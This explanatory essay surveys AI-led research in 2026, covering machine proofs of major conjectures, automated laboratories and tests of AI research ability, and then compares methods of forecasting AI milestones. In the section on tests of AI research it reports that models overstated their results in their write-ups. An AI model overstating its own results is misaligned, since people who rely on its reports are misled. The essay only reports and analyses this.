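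A judge would therefore need to know how the discovery was made, which is often harder to establish than its importance. The challenge also excludes AI's most impressive research so far, which has been in mathematics, a field with no Nobel Prize.

### Who chose the problems in mathematics?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, years before most forecasters expected one.

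Levent Alpöge chose the problem and initially set the direction, according to his statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work on the real one. But he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He gives an example he expects to astonish other mathematicians. The argument needed a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of the length of the sum being estimated. Another company's AI apparently contributed too, since the timeline in his statement begins with a result that OpenAI published on October 6 and ends on November 16.

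Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone, because it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, also says that the result seems to have needed the mathematician's expertise, unlike other recent results. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, gives this view some support. A staff member had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. However, on Alpöge's timeline, that attempt came before the OpenAI result, so expert guidance was not the only thing that had changed by November.

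The August by-product is also closer to an example of an AI choosing its own question than anything in the November proof, because nobody had asked for a better bound. But improving the bound was a well-known, smaller problem related to the one Claude had been given.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture involved much less human steering. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

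OpenAI released this proof on October 6 along with hundreds of other results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model, and Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most came from a single prompt to a single agent. So OpenAI chose the problems, but earlier mathematicians had posed them and developed the theory around them. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs, so the exact human contribution to the rest is hard to check.

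The third major result concerns the number of operations needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers, or matrices. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations, so doubling *n* means eight times the work. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the eventual answer to be 2. In November, OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling *n* means about 4.8 times the work with the best possible method. The model was therefore not just filling in the details of an answer experts already believed. OpenAI again chose a famous problem. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, which OpenAI had published in October.

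People chose the problem in all three cases, and in others as well. When Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, he thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

Choosing good problems may matter less in mathematics than it used to, because attempts have become so cheap. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. The model solved special cases of 27% of the 372 and fully solved another 63%, or about 234, which is 6% of all the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. A company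 with those odds can try every problem and publish what works, without needing good taste in problems.

But this strategy relies on people having already listed the problems worth solving. Picking the Riemann hypothesis takes no insight, since mathematicians had agreed on its importance for more than a century. Posing a new question that other mathematicians later come to care about would be much stronger evidence of leadership. The strategy also favors problems that AI happens to find easy. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

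Autonomy and significance did not go together in these projects, just as King describes. In August, Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians have accepted since the 1990s, into a form a computer can check. The agents worked for eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Alpöge intervened far more often in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that work ranks around Level 2 on King's scale, below both the Fermat project and a robot that studied yeast in the 2000s.

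### Winning acceptance

Other mathematicians could not referee the Riemann proof in the usual way. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

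The computer checks took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four of them:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
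4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The third check needs this comparison because a computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. For example, if a careless definition makes a condition impossible to meet, any theorem about objects that meet it is trivially true.

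These checks persuaded mathematicians that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone understands why yet. Specialists cannot make sense of Alpöge's outline of the argument, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have, however, unpacked OpenAI's proof of a weaker version. That gives other mathematicians ideas they can use on their own problems, which is much of what they want from a proof. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Riemann proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it will also provide such ideas.

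Acceptance also involves someone taking responsibility for the work. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which reserves credit and responsibility for people. David Holmes, one of its authors, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles. An author had the idea, wrote the text, would be embarrassed by a mistake and could answer questions. OpenAI signs its AI's papers with the company's name, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author.

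Holmes says a language model cannot fill all these roles. That seems right, but not all of them bear on whether AI led the research. Embarrassment and legal responsibility depend on how people treat AI systems, so an AI could lack both even if it had done everything else. Anyone can test whether an AI can answer questions about a proof and repair it when someone finds a gap. Proofs in research mathematics often need repairs. Four days after the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired fourteen others.

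### When the check is an experiment

Biologists and chemists need experiments, rather than a checking program, to settle most of their claims. Experiments cost money, take time and can fail for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. In an automated laboratory, for example, King notes that a robot may receive the right command but fail physically, or a statistical analysis may be correct but answer the wrong question. An AI that led research would have to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment, which King regards as one of the abilities systems still need for higher autonomy.

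Automated laboratories already choose their own experiments. King calls them self-driving laboratories when the results of one round determine the next. He traces the design to Eve, Adam's successor, which screened compounds for early drug discovery. The software predicts which experiments look promising, robots run them, instruments measure the results, and the software updates its predictions and chooses again. A-Lab uses this cycle to synthesize inorganic materials, and SAMPLE uses it to design, build and test proteins. But people decide in advance which materials or proteins to explore and which properties to improve, so both systems remain at about Level 3.

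Software agents can search more freely when the data already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense against viruses that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system does, and finding out will require laboratory work.

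Scientists also disagree about how independent the search was. CNN (October 2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, interviewed Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

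These positions could both be true, because Anthropic's statement is about whether the Copenhagen work leaked to the company, while Mestre's suspicion is about what the company's own staff told the agents. If the staff named a family of enzymes and a place to look, the agents efficiently carried out a search based on somebody else's idea. If the staff only asked for something new and interesting, the agents also helped choose what to look for. The enzyme would be the same in either case, so studying it can't show which instructions the staff gave.

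Mathematicians had a similar argument in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumors about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. King proposes that every scientific claim from an AI carry a machine-readable record that separates human contributions from the machine's. A full log of prompts would help in both disputes if outsiders could see it.

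Skill can do little to shorten the waiting in research, and medicine is the clearest example. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 it announced a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

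Patients with this kind of scarring lose lung capacity slowly, so a trial has to run long enough for treated and untreated patients to diverge. Suppose a drug preserves 100 milliliters of capacity over a year, while patients' individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 250 milliliters. A trial would need about 100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level. After three months, the expected difference would be only 25 milliliters. If individual variation stayed the same, detecting a difference one-fourth as large would take 16 times as many patients, about 1,600 in each group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. A three-month trial of any size would also miss side effects that appear after a year.

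AI can still save time around the trial. It may find suitable patients faster, or propose better drugs so that fewer trials fail. But even an AI that designed perfect drugs would have to wait for patients' results, unless regulators came to trust its predictions enough to accept less evidence. That trust would itself have to come from a record of completed trials.

The long wait for results also makes the choice of question far more important than in mathematics. OpenAI could tolerate failing on more than 90% of its problems, but no company could run 4,000 Phase 3 trials to find the 6% that work.

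### Three tests of AI research

Research on AI itself lies between mathematics and medicine, because it requires real experiments but they run on computers. AI companies closely track AI's ability to do this research, and some have written thresholds for it into their safety policies. Three groups published tests of this ability between July and October 2026, with apparently conflicting results.

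In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished and had the original researchers judge the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments.

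| Test | What the AI received | What it had to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A goal and thousands of dollars of experiments | A new training method | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two research questions | The whole study | Agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results |
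| *TasteVal* | Eight open-ended tasks and a coding agent | Experiments and conclusions | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the human experts |

The *TasteVal* figure is more impressive than it may look because Jaffe and Sherburn, who recruited 24 experts, compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task, not the average. The model was 2.3 times as efficient, which means its experiments needed roughly 43% as much computing to make the same progress.

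One reason the result is consistent with the other two is that it measures a narrower skill. A cook who gets the salt right in three tastings when others need seven is 2.3 times as efficient, but hasn't invented a dish. Epoch's test required a model to come up with the idea that the human researchers had. A model could be excellent at choosing which of its ideas to try next and still never have that one.

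The models also differed. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on their tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a model from about three and a half months before Opus 5.5 would only have matched the best human attempt, and earlier models would have fallen short. The models Epoch tested were older than Opus 5.5, as were those available to Kirgis and colleagues in July. Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. Those two had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores reflect both recall and invention.

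Epoch's comparison also sets a higher bar than *TasteVal*'s, which compares the model with individuals who worked on the same tasks. Epoch compares it with published training methods, and people publish the methods that work. A method good enough to serve as a benchmark probably succeeded where many other researchers' attempts failed. A competent human given the same problem and budget might also have achieved much less than 100% of the gain, so I would not read the 15% figure as meaning that GPT-5.6 Sol is about a seventh as good as a human researcher.

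After these allowances, the remaining weakness is in judging finished work. Both of Epoch's models overstated their results in their write-ups. The agents in the July study did all the required engineering, but reached conclusions that the people who knew the questions best would not accept. Newer models showed the same weakness in Epoch's office tests in November. Choosing good experiments doesn't fix this, because a researcher can run the right experiment and still overstate what it shows.

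In mathematics, a proof checker makes up for the same weakness by automatically rejecting bad proofs, regardless of the model's confidence. AI research has partial substitutes, since researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores. But people still have to judge whether the improvement is new, important or likely to hold for larger models, because no program can yet determine this.

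Repeating Epoch's test on the newest models requires a good method that people have invented but not yet published. Its inventors would have to keep it secret until the models have taken the test.

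## Do the stages have to come in a fixed order?

Some forecasters pay special attention to whether AI can do AI research, because they think every other stage will follow quickly once it can. Others think the stages must come in order, or that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. These forecasters disagree about how much an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis should change a forecast for household robots.

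### A ladder from agency to science

The most intuitive order starts with agency. Research takes months, so an AI must be able to pursue a goal unaided before it can lead a study. Most sciences also need experiments, so the AI must control equipment too, and scientific leadership comes last. (Sam Altman's sequence, which ends with robots, already departs from this order.)

The first premise is true almost by definition, because leading research includes carrying a question through to a result. An AI that leads research in chemistry must be an autonomous agent in chemistry, but not necessarily anywhere else. The agents that settled open questions in mathematics still couldn't organize a wedding, so an AI can evidently produce important results before it has general agency.

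The second premise is weaker. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a biologist who runs a group can leave the pipetting to technicians. Even when an experiment needs a robot, the robot may need very little physical skill. In the 2000s, a robot called Adam chose and ran its own experiments on yeast, long before any robot could tidy an unfamiliar bedroom. An AI without hands can do biology, but only as fast as people or automated laboratories can run its experiments.

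### AI research first

Cotra's argument doesn't require AI to control the physical world first, since most AI research runs on computers. She expects AI to speed up AI research until it produces systems that can learn new skills from very little data, which would then learn robotics and chipmaking. In Planned Obsolescence, she estimates that the field would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands at research parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt the field more than losing the people.

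MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a similar sequence, in which automated research leads to a burst of new technology and then to rapid industrial growth. They base this on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. If AI did 1% as much research as people and that ratio grew 25-fold a year, AI would do a quarter as much as people after one year, overtake them about five months later, and do about six times as much by the end of the second year.

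That arithmetic holds only if AI can replace human labor, including the judgment that models still lacked in the tests of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an uneven speedup. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would gain the most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, would gain less.

The least certain part of Cotra's argument is the step from research to physical skill. It depends on transfer, in which practice in one domain greatly reduces the practice needed to learn another. As an illustration, Cotra suggests that ten million rounds of video games might reduce the real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000.

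### Learning on the job

In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan debated this step in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI will have to learn many skills by doing real work in real organizations. Developers then have to wait for unusual cases to come up, and few customers want to be using the system when it mishandles one. In his slides, Narayanan describes a loop in which adoption supplies the experience for the next round of innovation, so innovation can't get far ahead of adoption, which happens at human speed.

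Self-driving cars are the standard example. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes much of their delay to the need for field trials, which gather the data used to train the next generation of software. In 2017, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected the public to be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 US cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one, depending on whether the Phoenix service counts.

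The harm an error can do matters as well as the supply of data. Companies can release a research tool while it is still unreliable and learn from its failures, because its mistakes waste a reader's time. They have to be more careful with a shopping agent, which can spend a customer's money by mistake.

Christiano disagrees. He thinks the delay in self-driving mostly shows that current algorithms learn much less efficiently than people. People learn to operate unfamiliar machinery within tens of hours, so not every learner needs to drive millions of miles. If Christiano is right, the limit on the speed of progress comes from those algorithms, and better AI research could remove it. Cotra's and Narayanan's views depend mainly on this question, which nobody has settled.

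Narayanan also describes limits that apply after an AI has learned the skill. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that companies still have to build products and reorganize work, and that regulation takes time. These limits delay the economic effects of a stage but not the stage itself. They could explain why the economic effects of AI stayed small after models matched industry experts on a benchmark of realistic job tasks, though Epoch AI attributes this to the benchmark.

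### Which abilities came first

By late 2026, AI was much better at mathematics and easily checked software than at office work that needs judgment, and it was worse still at housework. Narayanan's argument explains this order well. A proof checker or a set of software tests can identify endless failed attempts at almost no cost, so developers don't have to wait for failures to learn from.

Even skeptics of AI companies' claims accept the progress in software. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues replied that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had published neither the prompt nor the code. But they agreed there was growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

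The same order fits Cotra's view, because she too expects digital work to come first. An AI that learned a messy real-world skill mostly in the laboratory would separate the two views. Narayanan's examples of such a skill were self-driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He said a reliable wedding planner would be very convincing even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. The evidence so far favors Narayanan. By Cotra's assessment, AI still couldn't plan a wedding reliably in August 2026. Robots also still needed hours of demonstrations for individual household tasks.

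But Cotra's prediction is about what happens after AI research reaches parity. No company has shown that it has reached that point, so clumsy robots in 2026 don't refute her. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence for the earlier part of her sequence. If a company reached parity and robots still needed hours of demonstrations for each new chore a few years later, that would be strong evidence against her view.

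Progress in mathematics is a small surprise given her account. She expected AI research and AI production to set the pace for everything else, yet AI proved famous conjectures in the same autumn that Epoch AI reported that models fell well short of a new training method devised by humans. Whether work could be checked automatically seems to have mattered more than whether it would help build better AI.

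### Multiplying the stages

Forecasters who break a prediction into stages often multiply the stages' probabilities. This is valid only if each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier stages having happened.

Suppose there are five stages, and each has a 50% chance of happening by a certain date. If the stages are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each success instead raises the chance of the next stage to 80%, the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%.

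In the second case, each stage can still have a 50% chance on its own. If a stage has an 80% chance after the previous one succeeds and a 20% chance after it fails, its overall chance is the average of the two, which is 50%. If a single cause decided all five stages together, the chance of all five happening would also be 50%. Five separate forecasts of 50% are therefore compatible with a 3%, 20% or 50% chance of all five happening.

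The disagreement about order is largely about these conditional probabilities. Two forecasters could both give a 50% chance that AI will lead scientific research by 2035 and a 40% chance that it will control the physical world by then. One agrees with Cotra and thinks physical control is 70% likely if AI leads research but only 10% likely if it doesn't. The other agrees with Narayanan and puts those chances at 44% and 36%. The first forecaster therefore gives a 35% chance of AI reaching both stages, and the second gives 22%. If AI did come to lead research, the first would raise the forecast for physical control from 40% to 70%, while the second would raise it only to 44%.

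Forecasters have made large updates of this kind. Early in 2026, after seeing agents complete huge software projects, a researcher at Redwood Research almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. A success can also make the next stage look closer. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year.

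Such updates are hard to make in advance. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages at 50% each. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's estimate, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, since unlikely things do happen. The mistake was to give the late stages the same odds as the early ones, because a candidate who had passed four stages was probably stronger than Silver had thought.

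Yudkowsky adds that people overlook alternative routes to an outcome and tend to give each stage a middling probability. Ten stages at a cautious-sounding 70% each multiply to less than 3%, so a skeptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, questioned whether the method is a fallacy. Businesses often use it to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, with decent results. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. But a business can measure how many people who reach one page go on to the next, while AI forecasters have to guess their conditional probabilities because nobody has a record of what usually happens to robotics after AI research is automated.

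### Ten steps to 0.4%

The best-known use of the method for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). They set a very high bar, requiring AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave each step a probability that assumes the steps above it succeed.

| Step needed by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
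| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| A massive expansion of chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

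The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1%, those of the last five to 38%, and all ten to 0.4%. No single step looks hopeless. The geometric mean is 58%, and raising the seven lowest probabilities to 80% would have given a product of about 16%.

One commenter objected that the risk of depression was estimated from the historical record, whereas in the world the earlier steps describe, AI would already be doing a lot of valuable work, which should make a severe depression less likely. Sanders agreed that such a world would be hard to predict, but replied that only weaker or more expensive AI could be assumed to help, because the first AGI can't help build the chips needed for its own training. The depression estimate hardly matters, since raising that step from 95% to 99% leaves the total at 0.4%. Conditioning too little on the earlier steps would matter much more in the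 second and third steps, where the probabilities are low.

Christiano's more basic objection is that AI doesn't need to pass every step separately, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If five independent quantities each vary symmetrically around their average, the chance that all five are above average is about 3%, but the chance that their sum is above average is 50%. He thinks AI progress is more like the sum. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and a sufficiently capable AI could work with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need extraordinary ones.

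Sanders answered that their conditional probabilities already allowed for connections between the steps. This doesn't answer the objection, because the five quantities in Christiano's example are independent. Conditioning changes nothing, and the product still gives the chance of something that didn't need to happen. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after reading further, because the estimate of running costs covers a wide range of computing needs, including AI far more efficient than the brain.

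Christiano also thought the list neglected automated research. People can learn to do research and development with about 20 years of experience, so an AI that ran ten times as fast might need only two. It could then help automate physical work. Sanders agreed that they probably disagreed most about how quickly AI would improve itself. He thought OpenAI had about 400 employees, and argued that automating half their work would give the company the output of 800 people, but that researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

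He also expected the need for real-world feedback to slow AI progress. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go quickly because a computer could simulate the board and score the games, whereas a self-driving car has to drive real miles and have people label its mistakes. Cotra and Narayanan had the same argument about speed limits two years later.

The last reply is that the 0.4% estimate covers deployment as well as capability. As Second Thoughts points out, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were predicting when human-level robots would be available in large numbers at an affordable price, not when a single AGI would first run in a laboratory. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled the world's economic output. Someone could therefore accept their estimate and still expect AI to lead scientific research well before 2043.

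The reply that stages can partly substitute for one another weakens the estimate more than the other three. It also applies to any other series of milestones whose stages can do so.

### Where a profile works better

Stages come in a fixed order when each one includes the one before it. Cotra's thresholds work this way within a single sector, since AI that contributes more than people do must be able to produce something without them. The order is also fixed when one stage is a real prerequisite for the next, as making silicon wafers is for making chips.

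Autonomous agency, physical-world control and scientific leadership don't include one another, and AI can have one of them in some kinds of work but not in others. A profile that records each ability separately for each kind of work describes AI in late 2026 better than a position in a fixed sequence of stages.

| Kind of work | Works without step-by-step direction | Acts in the physical world | Chooses important questions |
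|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, on many problems | Not needed | Not shown |
| Easily checked software | Mostly | Not needed | People choose the projects |
| AI research | Does the engineering but misjudges results | Hardly needed | Not shown |
| Laboratory biology | On fixed questions | With specialized robots | Not shown |
| Housework | On some simple chores | Yes, but unreliably | Not relevant |

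Even this table leaves out a lot. Second Thoughts lists ten properties that AGI could acquire at different times. Besides skill, independence and physical ability, they include speed, reliability, the number of copies that available hardware can run, and whether anyone has adopted the system. Most of them vary from one use to another.

The disadvantage of a profile is that it doesn't give a single date, so a forecaster has to start from a particular decision and ask which entries it depends on. A hospital that wants robots to lift patients needs strength, reliability and an acceptable price at the same time, but it doesn't need the robots to be good at mathematics. The chance of having all three by 2035 is again a product of conditional probabilities, but each factor is now the probability of something the hospital needs.

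Profiles would matter less if AI's abilities began to improve together. Cotra expected this to happen, and Narayanan asked her why, since reasoning models seemed to be making AI more uneven by improving most in subjects with clear right answers. She replied that the change might come suddenly, because AI companies are aiming for a system that can learn almost anything from a few examples.

They agreed that this kind of learning is worth measuring but hard to test, since outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. One approach is to give a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data. Both would want to see the model reach human-level fluency. Cotra found the one such study she had read unsatisfying because the model didn't reach that level.

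## How do forecasters put dates on the stages?

Some forecasters date a stage by extending a measured trend until it reaches the level they think the stage requires. Others poll AI researchers, question a standing panel, or collect predictions on a public website. People who run AI companies also make their own predictions. The resulting median dates range from 2027 to 2116.

### Three trends toward the Automated Coder

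The AI Futures Project has the most detailed trend model. It tracks progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upward for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters then estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes three ways of doing this.

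The original method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can finish at a given success rate. The forecaster chooses the horizon an AC would need and calculates when the trend will reach it. But nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is.

People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. Suppose an AC needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from the Mythos preview's 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, that takes a little over nine doublings. At four months each, the AC arrives in mid-2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in mid-2028. If each takes 10% more, it arrives in early 2031. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Model could move the AC from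 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

The second way uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The third uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly tenfold a year. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have just after building an AC. If that were 30 times today's revenue, the leading company would reach it in 18 months at tenfold annual growth. The project expects growth to slow, and at sixfold a year it would take 23 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company devotes to customers.

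The three forecasters give uplift the most weight. They find it easier to guess an AC's uplift than its revenue or time horizon. They also expect uplift to grow closer to exponentially, so it matters less whether doublings speed up. But uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

### How the uplift calculation works

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

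months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at the AC, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, which would put the AC in May 2028.

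| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x at the AC | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 4x now | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2x now | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04x now | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

The alternative values in the table draw on an experiment, a survey and a model. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR experiment that measured an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks this range is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April, employees' answers averaged 4x. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x as the typical uplift at the AC, though the forecasters think the true figure is somewhat lower.

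The forecast date depends most on present uplift, which is awkward because that uplift is already happening. The target matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds only four months, because the increase is less than one doubling.

The five-month doubling time is also partly a judgment. In surveys of Anthropic employees, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The second survey covered a model that was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argues that employees' exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless it is getting worse. That is right if employees exaggerated equally in both surveys, but they may not have, because the first figure is a median among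 selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI automates more coding tasks, uplift grows faster, and the faster research produces better AI. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods of setting the AC's requirements. He checked them against *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped write in 2025. If real events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

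This agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, since he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement would be better evidence if three separate teams had made the guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output for whatever it leaves out. These were their AC forecasts in August:

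| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the project's previous model and was glad he had. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The three forecasters use the same model and much of the same evidence, but their 90% dates differ by up to 40 years.

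The same forecasters had already moved their dates in the spring. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of the main reasons was a faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo had assumed that they doubled every 5.5 months and now assumed every four months.

### What changed in November

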